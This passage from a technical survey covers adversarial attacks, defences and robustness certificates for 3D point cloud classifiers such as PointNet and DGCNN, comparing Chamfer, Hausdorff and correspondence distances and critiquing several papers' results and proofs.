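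Deleting points leaves the one-sided distance at exactly 0, and Zhang and colleagues note that the two-sided distance barely changes, so for this attack they had to limit the number of deleted points instead. They choose the points by estimating how much each deletion would lower the true class's score. If the toy PointNet has three points with features (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3), deleting the first point lowers the second pooled feature from 0.9 to 0.3, and deleting the second point lowers the first pooled feature from 0.7 to 0.4. The attack multiplies each drop by the effect of that feature on the true class's score. If both features have an effect of 1, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.3, so the attack deletes the first point. It then recalculates the estimates for the remaining points, because another point may now supply the maximum.

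Deleting 40 of the 1,024 points this way lowered accuracy to 78.89%, and deleting 200 lowered it to 67.58%. Deleting similar numbers of points at random had little effect on accuracy.

The attack that attaches points limits both their number and the Chamfer distance. It places the new points at random and then moves only those. With 100 new points and a budget of 2.0, PointNet still classified 75.12% of the clouds correctly. The budget is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues treat the attached points' average gap to the original cloud as equal to the average for the whole changed cloud. Under their formula, the 1,024 original points have gaps of 0. If the attached points have an average gap of 2.0, the distance for the whole cloud is 100 × 2.0 / 1,124, or about 0.18.

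The budget is large under either interpretation, since the whole object fits in a sphere of radius 1. Xiang and colleagues fooled a PointNet every time with fewer added points, placed much closer to the object. The 75.12% therefore probably results from a weak search and is poor evidence of how robust the network is.

A Hausdorff budget is easier to enforce than a Chamfer budget. The largest gap stays below a bound exactly when every point's own gap does, so an attack can correct each point separately. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Adversarial Shape Perturbations on 3D Point Clouds*, use this in an attack that keeps every point near the object's surface:

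1. They build a mesh of triangles from the clean cloud to approximate the surface.
2. They move the points along the gradient that increases the network's classification loss. Each of the 20 steps has a Frobenius length of at most 0.05.
3. After each step, they find the nearest place on the mesh for every point. A point more than 0.05 from the mesh moves back until it is within that bound.

The attack fooled PointNet on 89.8% of the clouds it had classified correctly, PointNet++ on 98.8% and DGCNN on 34.5%.

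These successes do not show that the Hausdorff distance between clouds is at most 0.05, because sliding a point along the surface does not increase the distance measured here. If 1,024 points evenly cover a sphere of radius 1, neighbouring points are about 0.12 apart. A point that slides into the middle of a gap is about 0.07 from the nearest original point but still at distance 0 from the surface. Liu and colleagues allowed this movement deliberately, since they wanted to avoid visible changes and a shift along the surface is hard to see.

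In an earlier paper, *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (Liu, Yu and Su, 2019), the same researchers kept every moved point on the surface by projecting it back onto the triangle it came from. This attack fooled PointNet on 26.0% of the ModelNet40 clouds and PointNet++ on 24.5%, compared with 90.1% and 96.4% for the same gradient attack without the projection. Larger steps raised the success rate only to 30–40%. Moving points along an unchanged surface can therefore be enough to change the label, but for most clouds this attack also needed to move them off the surface. The later version did much better with its bound of 0.05, although it also used twice as many steps and a different projection.

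### Removing outliers

Many attacks leave a few points far from the rest, so a simple defence is to delete them before classification. Liu and colleagues calculate each point's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours and delete the point if that distance is more than one standard deviation above the mean for the cloud. They tested the defence on 16 easily distinguished ModelNet40 classes. An unprojected gradient attack had fooled PointNet on 74.2% of the clouds, and outlier removal reduced this to 16.2%. Adversarial training, which adds attacked clouds to the training data, reduced it only to 37.1%.

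In their later experiments on all 40 classes, Liu and colleagues ran an attack on PointNet with a Chamfer penalty and a small Frobenius penalty. Outlier removal reduced its success rate from 100% to 49.3%, and reduced that of the attack that stays near the surface from 89.8% to 46.9%. Outlier removal was less effective against their "adversarial sinks" attack, whose success rate fell from 99.9% to 84.7%. This attack moves 30 control points, each of which pulls nearby points along with it, so no point ends up alone.

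A smooth deformation can also come from a better penalty. GeoA³, the attack by Wen and colleagues, minimises a targeted classification loss plus a weighted sum of three terms:

Chamfer + 0.1 × Hausdorff + curvature.

The curvature term penalises the rough surfaces that the two distances do not detect. For each point, the attack draws lines to its 16 nearest neighbours and measures how far these lines tilt out of the local surface plane. This value is 0 on a flat patch and rises towards 1 at a sharp spike. The penalty is the average squared difference between the value at each changed point and the value at its nearest original point.

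Wen and colleagues then left out one term at a time. The table gives the success rates on PointNet after a defence deleted the stated share of points, starting with the most isolated.

| Attack | None deleted | 1% deleted | 5% deleted | 20% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA³ | 100% | 83.47% | 52.61% | 11.71% |
| GeoA³ without Chamfer | 100% | 82.17% | 50.08% | 10.01% |
| GeoA³ without Hausdorff | 100% | 24.51% | 11.68% | 3.12% |
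| GeoA³ without curvature | 100% | 53.85% | 14.88% | 2.00% |
| Xiang and colleagues, moving points | 100% | 1.42% | 0.98% | 0.49% |

Without a defence, all five attacks look equally good. Once the defence deletes about ten of the 1,024 points (1%), the Hausdorff term makes the largest difference, and the Chamfer term matters little compared with the other two. When the defence deletes 10% or more, the curvature term becomes slightly more important than the Hausdorff term because it spreads the change over many points. GeoA³ also uses a more aggressive classification loss than Xiang and colleagues did, but this doesn't explain the gap, because their attack reached only 3.21% after the 1% deletion even with the same loss.

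Even attacks that change the shape smoothly usually depend on the exact positions of the points. Wen and colleagues built an attack variant that deforms the surface itself, then reconstructed a mesh from each adversarial cloud and sampled new points from it. Only 19.65% of the new clouds still fooled PointNet, 11.20% fooled PointNet++ and 8.24% fooled DGCNN.

A low attack success rate after outlier removal can make a classifier look more robust than it is if the attacker didn't account for the defence. Liu and colleagues tried a crude way to account for it, deleting about half of the points at random during each gradient step. This raised the success rate of their Frobenius attack from 56.9% to 70.1% on PointNet with outlier removal, but weakened the attack on PointNet++ and DGCNN.

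Zhang and colleagues try to detect attacked clouds instead of repairing them. They make many altered copies of a cloud by adding noise, rounding its coordinates or deleting random points, and reject the cloud if the class scores vary a lot between copies. For attacks at a Chamfer budget of 0.02, the best setting caught 80.78% of the adversarial clouds while rejecting 10% of the clean clouds that PointNet had classified correctly.

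They also tested an attack that follows the average gradient over many altered copies. At a budget of 0.05, it left accuracy at 64% or more, making it much weaker than the plain attack, which left accuracy at 9.25%. The detector still caught many of the inputs that fooled the classifier. However, this is not a very hard test of the detector, because the attack is designed to lower the true class's average score and doesn't directly reduce the variation that the detector measures.

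### Changing as few points as possible

Kim and colleagues add the number of changed points to the objective. Each point gets a shift eᵢ and a switch aᵢ, and its new position is pᵢ + aᵢeᵢ. The attack minimises

λ₁ × (number of switches that are on) + λ₂ × D(P, P′) + h(P′),

where h is the true class's lead over its strongest rival, or 0 once the label is wrong, and D can be the Chamfer or the Hausdorff distance. Gradient steps can't optimise switches that are either on or off, so the attack lets each aᵢ take any value from 0 to 1 and penalises their sum. At the end it turns on every switch that isn't exactly 0.

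Kim and colleagues also used the two-sided Chamfer and Hausdorff distances to score other attacks. These are some of the ModelNet40 results for attacks on PointNet that move points, where any wrong label counts as a success.

| Attack | Success rate | Points moved | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 89.38% | 36 | 0.000155 | 0.0188 |
| Xiang and colleagues | 85.9% | 967 | 0.000177 | 0.0238 |
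| Adversarial sinks, Liu and colleagues | 88.3% | 1,024 | 0.00765 | 0.192 |
| Points chosen at random | 55.56% | 413 | 0.000747 | 0.00249 |
| Points chosen from the critical points | 18.99% | 50 | 0.000115 | 0.00939 |

The attack by Kim and colleagues needs to change only about 4% of the points, and its low Chamfer distance appears to be mostly a by-product of changing so few. Their objective weights the number of changed points by λ₁ = 0.15 and the distance by λ₂ = 50. Changing 36 points therefore adds 5.4 to the objective, while a Chamfer distance of 0.000155 adds less than 0.01. A Hausdorff distance of 0.0188 would add 0.94.

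The two distances also rank the attacks differently. Moving 413 random points by tiny amounts gives the lowest Hausdorff distance in the table, but its Chamfer distance is almost five times that of the 36-point attack. The attack on critical points has the lowest Chamfer distance, but it succeeds on fewer than one cloud in five. The adversarial sinks, which survived outlier removal well, have a Chamfer distance about 50 times that of the 36-point attack and a Hausdorff distance about ten times as large. A valid certificate at a small radius could therefore still leave the network open to the sinks.

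Kim and colleagues report a success rate of 89.01% for an attack that adds 38 points. Their version of the attack by Xiang and colleagues added 200 points and succeeded 73.59% of the time, although the original had succeeded every time on a harder, targeted task. Some of the differences between attacks in such comparisons probably come from how the attacks were set up.

The same problem affects comparisons between networks. The 36-point attack used more points on DGCNN, 107 on average, and succeeded on only 62.16% of the clouds, which makes DGCNN look the most robust of the five networks Kim and colleagues tested. DGCNN also held up best against the gradient attack by Zhang and colleagues, who suspect that its changing neighbour links disturb the gradients. Adversarial examples would then be harder to find but would still exist. Results from Liu and colleagues support this suspicion, since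 the attack with a Chamfer penalty fooled DGCNN on 99.6% of the clouds and the adversarial sinks fooled it on all of them.

### Attacks and defences in 2026

In *APC*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three old but still widely used networks, PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, against eleven attacks. These include GeoA³ and the attacks by Xiang and colleagues that add or move points. The table shows the networks' accuracy on ModelNet40 with and without APC, a defence that repairs point clouds before classification.

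| Network | Clean, no defence | Average under attack, no defence | Worst attack, no defence | Average under attack, APC | Worst attack, APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.6% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| PointNet++ | 89.1% | 41.4% | 1.8% | 84.9% | 75.9% |
| DGCNN | 90.1% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 83.4% | 75.4% |

The average understates how vulnerable the undefended PointNet++ is, because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. Some attacks in the comparison were weak against this network, whose accuracy was still 84.4% under the attack that adds points and 80.9% under the one that moves points. In the earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues, an attack with a Chamfer penalty fooled PointNet++ on 97.7% of the clouds it had classified correctly.

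APC is a small network that corrects a cloud by shifting each point. It calculates the shift from features of the point's neighbourhood and of the whole cloud. Jung and colleagues train APC on pairs of clean and attacked clouds, and delete outliers before applying it. One part of the training loss rewards correct classification, another compares the classifier's features for the repaired and clean clouds, and a third measures the distance between the two clouds, normally with a one-sided, squared Chamfer distance.

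Replacing the Chamfer distance with the Hausdorff distance made almost no difference. On ModelNet40, average accuracy under attack was 84.7% with Chamfer and 84.5% with Hausdorff for PointNet, 84.9% and 85.1% for PointNet++, and 83.4% with both for DGCNN. On ScanObjectNN, accuracy was higher with Chamfer by 0.8 percentage points for PointNet and by 0.1 for each of the other two. The distance term itself contributes little. When Jung and colleagues trained with the classification loss alone, average accuracy on ModelNet40 was 83.6%. Adding the Chamfer term raised it to 84.0%, while adding the feature comparison instead raised it to 84.6%.

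The choice of training attacks matters more. With the amount of training data held constant, PointNet's average accuracy rose from 75.5% with one type of attack to 82.2% with two and 84.7% with three. One type keeps neighbouring points close together, another hides its changes in complex parts of the shape, and the third deletes important points. Deletion remained the most damaging attack on all three defended networks even though APC had trained on it, perhaps because APC can shift points but cannot add any.

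On ModelNet40, APC lowers accuracy on clean clouds by at most 2.7 percentage points. It takes about 0.002 seconds per cloud, while IF-Defense, an older method that reconstructs the surface, takes 3.2 seconds. IF-Defense also has lower average accuracy under attack on all three networks.

These results can't be compared with a certified accuracy at a given radius, because Jung and colleagues report accuracy for each attack but not the Chamfer or Hausdorff distances of the attacked clouds. They also attack the classifier alone, then use APC to repair the adversarial clouds. An attacker who knew about APC could follow the gradient through both networks and look for changes that survive the repair.

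## Extending coordinate-wise certificates to reordered point clouds

Most certificates for point cloud classifiers use coordinate-wise distances, but the classifiers usually ignore the order of the rows. For a classifier that does, a certificate for the Frobenius distance also holds for the correspondence distance, with the same radius and no extra computation. Ignoring row order isn't enough to extend the certificate to the Chamfer or Hausdorff distance.

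### Certifying a Frobenius radius with Gaussian noise

Gaussian randomized smoothing works with any classifier, because it uses only the labels that the classifier returns. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022), in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*, apply it to a cloud X in these steps:

1. Add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of X.
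2. Classify the noisy cloud with an ordinary network, the base classifier, and repeat this many times.
3. Return the most common label. This vote defines a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it rather than to the base classifier.
4. Calculate a lower bound p on the probability that the base classifier gives this label to a noisy copy of X.
5. If p is above 0.5, certify the Frobenius radius

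r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, Φ(2.326) ≈ 0.99, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.326.

The formula comes from a worst case. Many different base classifiers could label 99% of the noisy copies "chair", and the certificate has to hold for all of them. Suppose an attacker moves the cloud from X to X′. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, identifies the base classifier that loses the most "chair" votes in this move. It divides the space of all clouds with a flat boundary, at right angles to the direction from X to X′, and returns "chair" only on the side that contains X. Along this direction, the noise is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the chair side, the boundary must be 2.326σ away from X. After a move of length d, the share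 of "chair" votes is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ ),

which stays above one half as long as d is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). No other base classifier with the same p does worse, so the radius is valid for the real network too.

With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.2 × 2.326 = 0.465. An attacker could reach this radius by moving one point by 0.465, or by moving all 1,024 points by 0.465 / 32 = 0.0145 each. The noise is far larger in total than either change, since the Frobenius distance between X and a noisy copy is about 0.2 × √3,072 = 11.1. It moves a typical point by about 0.2 × √3 = 0.35. The base classifier must still label nearly all the noisy copies correctly, so researchers train it on clouds with the same amount of noise.

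For a neural network, p usually has to be estimated by sampling. Schuchardt and Günnemann classify 1,000 noisy copies to choose the label and 10,000 more to bound its probability from below with 99.9% confidence. The sample size limits the radius, because even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound is only 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit would rise to only about 3.8σ. The certificate is also probabilistic, since each lower bound has up to a 0.1% chance of being too high. One should therefore expect up to two or three incorrect bounds among the 2,468 clouds in the ModelNet40 test set.

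### From Frobenius distance to correspondence distance

Suppose a classifier f ignores the order of the points, and a certificate covers every cloud within Frobenius distance r of X. Let X′ be any cloud at a correspondence distance of less than r from X. Then f gives X′ the same label as X, for the following reasons:

1. By the definition of the correspondence distance, some reordering of X′, written PX′, has a Frobenius distance of less than r from X.
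2. The Frobenius certificate covers PX′, so f(PX′) = f(X).
3. The classifier ignores order, so f(X′) = f(PX′), which equals f(X).

Schuchardt and colleagues prove this as part of a more general result that also covers tasks where the output should change with the input, such as predicting forces that rotate with a molecule. Conversely, a correspondence certificate is also a Frobenius certificate, because the correspondence distance never exceeds the Frobenius distance. For a classifier that ignores order, the true robust radius is therefore the same under both distances, and a successful Frobenius attack gives an upper bound on it.

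Suppose someone moves every point of a 1,024-point chair by 0.01 and then shuffles the rows. The Frobenius distance between the original and shuffled matrices is typically about 22.6, far outside the certified radius of 0.465. The correspondence distance is at most 32 × 0.01 = 0.32, so the extended certificate covers this cloud. The extended certificate covers a copy of the original certified ball for each of the 1,024! possible orders of the points. These copies contain no new shapes, since each cloud in them is a reordering of a cloud in the original ball. Issuing the certificate doesn't require a search through the orders, and finding the best pairing is necessary only to check whether a particular cloud lies within the certified radius.

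The same proof works for other coordinate-wise distances. If a certificate holds when every point moves by up to ε, it extends to the bottleneck distance, which is the longest single shift under the pairing of points that minimizes it.

For smoothing, step 3 requires the smoothed classifier to be invariant to point order, which the base classifier's invariance alone doesn't guarantee. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that Gaussian noise preserves this invariance. Every point receives independent noise with the same distribution, so shuffling a cloud and then adding noise gives the same distribution of clouds as adding noise and then shuffling. The base classifier's output doesn't depend on point order, so each label has the same probability for X as for any reordering of X, and the most likely label is also the same. The argument would fail if the first row received more noise than the others,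 because moving a point to another row would change how much noise it received.

The proof applies to the exact label probabilities. When they are estimated from a finite sample, a close vote can differ between two orderings of the same cloud, just as it can between two runs on the same matrix.

Gaussian noise also has the same distribution in every direction, so smoothing preserves a base classifier's invariance to rotations and translations. If the base classifier is invariant to rotations, translations and point order, the certificate extends to the registration distance.

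### What smoothing certified on ModelNet40

Schuchardt and colleagues tested this in 2023 on PointNet and DGCNN. Their PointNet includes an alignment step, but the output of the smaller network that computes the alignment also doesn't depend on point order, so the reduction still applies. They trained each network five times at each noise level, adding the same noise they later used for smoothing.

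| σ | Smoothed PointNet, clean accuracy | Smoothed DGCNN, clean accuracy | Largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88% | 90.4% | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | above 80% | above 80% | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 75.5% | 79.9% | 0.80 |

The last column is 3.2σ, which matches the largest certified correspondence distance reported, 0.8. If all 1,024 points move equally, a distance of 0.8 lets each move by only 0.025. More noise increases the radius that smoothing can certify but lowers accuracy on clean clouds.

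At σ = 0.05, PointNet and DGCNN have almost the same certified accuracy at most distances. At σ = 0.25, DGCNN's is up to 6.3 percentage points higher. This is better evidence of robustness than DGCNN's apparent resistance to some attacks, because those attacks can fail when gradients are unhelpful, and smoothing doesn't use gradients. Certifying the whole test set took 82 minutes for PointNet and 602 minutes for DGCNN on a newer graphics card, or about 2 and 15 seconds per cloud.

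These radii are in the same range as successful attacks on ordinary networks. For example, the point-moving attack by Xiang and colleagues has an average Frobenius distance of 0.3032. To certify that distance with σ = 0.2, at least 93.5% of the noisy copies must receive the winning label. A smoothed PointNet can therefore have guarantees at distances where attacks on an ordinary PointNet succeed, but it has lower clean accuracy.

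### Whether invariance can give a stronger certificate

The reduction uses the classifier's invariance only after the Frobenius certificate is complete, so the certificate must hold for every base classifier with the same p, including those that depend on the order of the points. Excluding order-dependent classifiers from the start might give a stronger guarantee.

Schuchardt and Günnemann compare orbit-based certificates with tight certificates. The orbit of a cloud is the set of all versions of it that a group of transformations can produce, such as all its rotations. An orbit-based certificate covers the ordinary certified ball and the orbit of every cloud in it, as the reduction above does for reorderings. A tight certificate is computed from the worst base classifier with the right invariance and the same p, which makes it the best certificate that one can prove from these two facts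 alone.

For translations, the two certificates are identical. For rotations, the tight certificate gives a strictly better bound on the vote for every changed cloud that isn't a rotation of the clean one. The improvement depends on how large σ is relative to the cloud's Frobenius norm. For a two-dimensional cloud with norm 0.01, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, the orbit-based certificate covers uniform rescaling up to a distance of about 0.4, and the tight one covers it up to 0.73. This cloud's norm is far smaller than σ, whereas ModelNet40 clouds have an average norm of 19.17, and the smoothed networks reached at least 50% accuracy only with σ of about 0.25 or less.

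The improvement disappeared in experiments on real data. Schuchardt and Günnemann used rotation-invariant classifiers on ModelNet40 and on two-dimensional clouds made from handwritten digits. They changed each cloud by a random perturbation of Frobenius length 0.1, rotated the result by up to 10°, and checked whether each certificate with σ = 0.1 covered it. The ordinary smoothing certificate covered almost no clouds rotated by 2°. This is unsurprising, since such a rotation can move an average ModelNet40 cloud by up to 0.67, while the largest radius for σ = 0.1 is 0.32. Rotation had almost no effect on the two invariance-aware certificates, but the tight certificate covered no cloud that the orbit-based one missed. It also took 6.3 seconds to compute for three-dimensional rotations, compared with less than a millisecond for the ordinary certificate.

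Schuchardt and Günnemann did not derive a tight certificate for reorderings, but a simple example shows that it could not have a larger radius. Consider a base classifier that adds up the x-coordinates of all points and returns "chair" if the sum is below a threshold. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the points, so the classifier ignores order. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction that shifts every point equally along the x-axis, so for that shift it is the worst case in the Neyman–Pearson argument. If it labels 99% of the noisy copies "chair" at σ = 0.2, shifting every point by 0.0145 towards the boundary produces a tie. This shift has a Frobenius distance of 0.465, so knowing that a classifier ignores order can't raise the radius above 0.465.

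A tight certificate could still cover additional clouds in other directions, for example when neighbouring points move past each other. The gain might be larger than for rotations. On a sphere of radius 1, 1,024 evenly spread points are about 0.12 apart, and noise with σ = 0.2 moves them about three times that distance. This makes it hard to tell neighbouring points apart in a noisy copy.

### Bounding PointNet layer by layer

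Unlike smoothing, which treats the network as a black box, a verifier uses the network's weights to calculate how far the network's scores can change. It therefore needs no noise and gives a certificate for the original network. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) introduced 3DCertify, the first verifier for point cloud networks. Existing verifiers lost a lot of precision at the max pooling layer, so 3DCertify uses a tighter bound there.

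*3DVerifier* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) extended verification to the complete PointNet, including its alignment steps. It bounds each layer's output above and below by linear functions of the input coordinates. A linear layer already has this form, but other operations need an approximation. For example, a ReLU returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z is known to lie between −1 and 3, the output is at least z and at most 0.75 × (z + 1).

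The alignment steps are harder to bound because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the changed cloud. Linear functions can still bound such a product. For example, if a is at least 1 and b is at least 2, then (a − 1)(b − 2) cannot be negative, so ab is at least 2a + b − 2. Mu and colleagues compute these bounds with closed-form formulas, which makes the method practical for larger networks. They report that it is orders of magnitude faster than 3DCertify on a large network and gives tighter bounds.

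Combining all the layers gives a linear lower bound on the margin between the correct class and each other class. Suppose this bound equals 2.0 at the clean cloud and its coefficients have a Frobenius norm of 4. A change of Frobenius length ε can lower the bound by at most 4ε, so the margin stays positive for every ε below 0.5. The approximations get looser as ε grows, so the method uses binary search to find the largest ε for which the bound stays positive.

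The definition and the formula that Mu and colleagues give for the l2 case don't quite match. Their perturbation set lets each point move by up to ε, but their general formula for the bound takes one norm over the coefficients of all the points together, which is the worst case for a Frobenius distance of ε. If each point could move by ε, the bound would need the sum of the separate norms for each point, which can be 32 times as large for 1,024 points. The Frobenius interpretation is the safe one, because the set in their definition contains the whole Frobenius ball of the same radius.

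PointNet ignores point order, so 3DVerifier's certificates for it also extend to the correspondence distance. Schuchardt and colleagues cite an average l2 radius of 0.959 for 3DVerifier and convert it to a certificate under that distance. For clouds of radius 1, this figure is plausible only as a Frobenius distance. If every point could move by 0.959, an attacker could pull nearly all the points of a chair and a lamp to the centre and make the two clouds almost identical.

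The average of 0.959 is larger than the maximum of 0.8 in the smoothing experiments, which suggests that using the weights can give larger certificates. The comparison is rough because Mu and colleagues verify only clouds that the network classifies correctly, and the two methods certify differently trained networks. 3DVerifier also can't certify DGCNN, whereas smoothing works with any classifier.

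Other certificates cover deformations described by a few parameters, such as a rotation angle. 3DCertify encloses all the clouds a transformation can produce and bounds the network's scores for them. TPC (Chu, Li and Li, 2022) and 3DeformRS (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) apply randomized smoothing to the deformation's parameters, for example by voting over randomly rotated copies. A certificate for rotations of up to 10° can cover clouds at a Frobenius distance of more than 3 from the original, but it doesn't cover a small movement of a single point.

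### Voting over frequency slices

FreqCert, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in November 2025, obtains l2 certificates by splitting a cloud into overlapping subsets, classifying each subset and taking the majority label. A small change to the cloud should affect only a minority of the subsets.

To choose the subsets, FreqCert links each point to its nearest neighbours and weights closer pairs more heavily. It computes patterns of variation over this graph, called graph frequencies. Low frequencies vary slowly across the object, while high frequencies can change sharply from one point to the next. FreqCert keeps the lowest K = 128 frequencies, finds the frequency at which each point responds most strongly, and divides the frequency range into m = 32 bands. For each band, it draws a slice of 128 points, favouring those whose strongest frequency lies near the middle of the band.

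Zhou and colleagues state two theorems. The first gives a radius within which no slice changes its label:

R_slice = g_min × Δλ / (4√K).

Here g_min is the smallest spectral margin of any point, where a point's spectral margin is the distance from its strongest frequency to the nearest band centre. Δλ is the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues of the graph at the cutoff K.

The second theorem allows some slices to change. With 32 slices, 15 can change without costing the winning label its majority, provided that all the slices agreed beforehand. If a point appears in at most κ slices, then p = ⌊15/κ⌋ points can change slices safely. The stated radius is

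R* = (Δλ × √K / 8) × √( g₍₁₎² + … + g₍ₚ₊₁₎² ),

where g₍₁₎, g₍₂₎ and so on are the spectral margins in increasing order. For a cloud of 1,024 points, 32 slices of 128 points mean that the average point appears in four slices. κ is therefore at least 4, and the theorem allows at most three points to change slices.

Both theorems bound the Frobenius norm of the change, not the per-point shifts in the formal definition. If all 1,024 points may move, a Frobenius radius of 0.12 guarantees a per-point radius of only 0.12 / 32, or about 0.004.

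A more serious problem is that the proofs only address which points belong to each slice. Even if a slice keeps the same points, their coordinates have changed, and the base classifier may give the slice a different label. Neither radius depends on the base classifier. Suppose it returns "chair" only if every coordinate exactly matches a stored value. Even a tiny shift of the whole cloud would then change every slice's label, yet both formulas could still give a positive radius. A valid certificate would also need a bound on how the base classifier responds when the points within a slice move.

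The proofs contain other errors. The first proof uses the inequality 2x + x² < x/2 for x below 1/4, but this is false for every positive x. The second proof starts from a threshold of gᵢ × Δλ / (4√K) for each point. Summing the squares of these thresholds and taking the square root gives a radius with the factor Δλ / (4√K), where the theorem has Δλ × √K / 8. For K = 128, the printed radius is 64 times as large as the one that follows from the thresholds. The proofs also treat the graph frequencies as fixed, but FreqCert calculates them from a graph that changes when the points move.

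The certified accuracies that Zhou and colleagues report therefore lack a valid proof. On ModelNet40, they stay above zero up to a distance of about 0.12, while the randomized smoothing baseline certifies nothing beyond 0.02. Zhou and colleagues attribute the baseline's poor result to noise disrupting the cloud's geometry and breaking the conditions for a certificate. But the smoothing theorem has no condition on the geometry. Noise that makes the base classifier less reliable reduces p and therefore the radius, but the certificate remains valid. The choice of σ = 0.5 probably explains much of the baseline's poor result, since it is twice the largest noise level that Schuchardt and colleagues used when they certified distances of up to 0.8.

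FreqCert may still be a useful empirical defence, though test results can't replace the missing proof. Zhou and colleagues report that PointNet with FreqCert reaches 78.9% accuracy under a gradient attack with a Frobenius distance of 1.25, compared with 74.1% for IF-Defense and 74.8% for DUP-Net, which removes outliers and then adds points.

### Why the reduction stops at the correspondence distance

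A valid Frobenius certificate does not imply a Chamfer or Hausdorff certificate, even when the classifier ignores order. Take an order-invariant classifier on the line that returns A if the average of the points is below 0.5, and B otherwise. The cloud {0, 0, 0, 1} has an average of 0.25, so its label is A. To change the label, an attacker must raise the sum of the points by 1. The smallest change in Frobenius distance that does this raises each of the four points by 0.25, for a distance of 0.5. The classifier's robust radius for this cloud is therefore exactly 0.5 under the Frobenius and correspondence distances.

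The cloud {0, 1, 1, 1} has an average of 0.75 and the label B. Its correspondence distance from the first cloud is 1.41, well beyond the robust radius, but its Chamfer and Hausdorff distances from that cloud are both 0. Since the label changes at distance 0, no positive radius can be certified under either distance.

A plain PointNet gives these two clouds the same scores because its output doesn't depend on how often a point is repeated. A smoothed PointNet is still invariant to the order of the points, but it may give the two clouds different labels. Gaussian noise moves the repeated points apart, so noisy copies of the first cloud have three points scattered around 0, while those of the second have three scattered around 1. The base classifier can label these noisy copies differently.

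For clouds of equal size, dividing a correspondence radius by the number of points, N, gives a certified radius in earth mover's distance (EMD). For 1,024 points, a correspondence radius of 0.465 guarantees an EMD radius of only about 0.00045. Moving a single point by 0.465 reaches this limit.

A correspondence certificate can also give a Hausdorff radius if the clean points are all distinct and the attacker can't change their number. Let s be the smallest distance between two clean points, and suppose the changed cloud is at a Hausdorff distance h < s/2. Every clean point then has a changed point within h, and no two clean points can share one, because they would be at most 2h < s apart. Since both clouds have N points, this pairs each clean point with a different changed point, and no shift is longer than h. The correspondence distance is therefore at most √N × h, so a certificate of radius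 r also covers every Hausdorff distance below the smaller of s/2 and r/√N.

s/2 is usually the tighter limit. Among 1,024 points drawn at random from a sphere of radius 1, the closest two are typically about 0.003 apart, so the argument holds only up to a Hausdorff distance of about 0.0015, even though r/√N is 0.0145 for r = 0.465. It also fails if the attacker adds even one point, because the correspondence distance is then undefined.

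## Hausdorff and earth mover's certificates from the pooling layer

Extending a coordinate-wise certificate gives only a tiny Hausdorff radius, and none if the attacker may add points. Networks built like PointNet allow a more direct approach. Their second network, g, receives only the pooled feature vector, so a bound on how far that vector can move also limits how far the class scores can move. Max pooling has such a bound under the Hausdorff distance, and mean pooling has one under the earth mover's distance (EMD). Both bounds hold for clouds of different sizes.

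### What PointNet's theorems guarantee

When Qi and colleagues introduced PointNet, they proved that a PointNet with enough max-pooled features can approximate, as closely as desired, any function of point sets that is continuous under the Hausdorff distance. Continuity here means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any two sets less than δ apart in Hausdorff distance have values less than ε apart.

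The proof divides space into small cells and gives each cell its own feature, which is large when a point lies in the cell. After max pooling, the vector shows which cells are occupied. This describes the cloud to within the size of a cell, which is precise enough to compute the function within the tolerance. The number of features grows quickly as δ shrinks. For δ = 0.1 in a unit cube, a cell's diagonal can't exceed 0.1, so the cube needs 18 cells along each edge, or 5,832 in total. Qi and colleagues note that a trained network finds a more compact description, and their network has 1,024 features.

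This theorem describes what a PointNet could compute with suitable weights. A particular trained network is also continuous, but its features may be so steep that δ is tiny, and the theorem gives no way to calculate δ.

Their other theorem does apply to a particular network and cloud. It uses two sets of points. The critical points supply the pooled maxima, and the upper-bound set contains every position in space where no feature exceeds its pooled value. In the toy case with a pooled vector of (0.7, 0.9), a position with features (0.6, 0.8) belongs to the upper-bound set, but one with features (0.8, 0.1) doesn't. Any cloud that contains all the critical points, and otherwise only points from the upper-bound set, has the same pooled vector as the original.

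The theorem covers some very large changes, such as deleting every non-critical point or adding thousands of points in parts of the upper-bound set that are far from the object. But it gives no radius, because it requires every critical point to stay exactly where it is. A critical point p has the pooled value for some feature. Unless p lies at a local peak of that feature, there are positions arbitrarily close to p where the feature is larger, and these lie outside the upper-bound set. Every Hausdorff ball around the cloud, however small, therefore contains clouds that the theorem doesn't cover.

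The limit on the number of critical points doesn't help much either. A network with 1,024 pooled features has at most 1,024 critical points, which is no restriction for a cloud of 1,024 points.

Qi and colleagues argue that the theorem, together with the continuity of the point features, explains PointNet's robustness. In their test, a PointNet trained with outliers stayed above 80% accuracy when 20% of the points were outliers scattered through the unit sphere. The experiments in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* cast doubt on that robustness, since attacks on PointNet succeeded, including some that targeted the critical points. The theorem is compatible with both results because it does not bound how much the output changes when a critical point moves.

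### How far a max-pooled feature can move

To get a radius, one needs to know how steep the features are. Let L_k be the Lipschitz constant of feature k, so that h_k(x) and h_k(y) differ by at most L_k × ‖x − y‖. Let u_k(X) be the largest value of h_k on the cloud X. Then

|u_k(X) − u_k(Y)| ≤ L_k × Hausdorff(X, Y).

The proof is short:

1. Suppose u_k(X) is the larger of the two, and let x be a point of X that supplies it.
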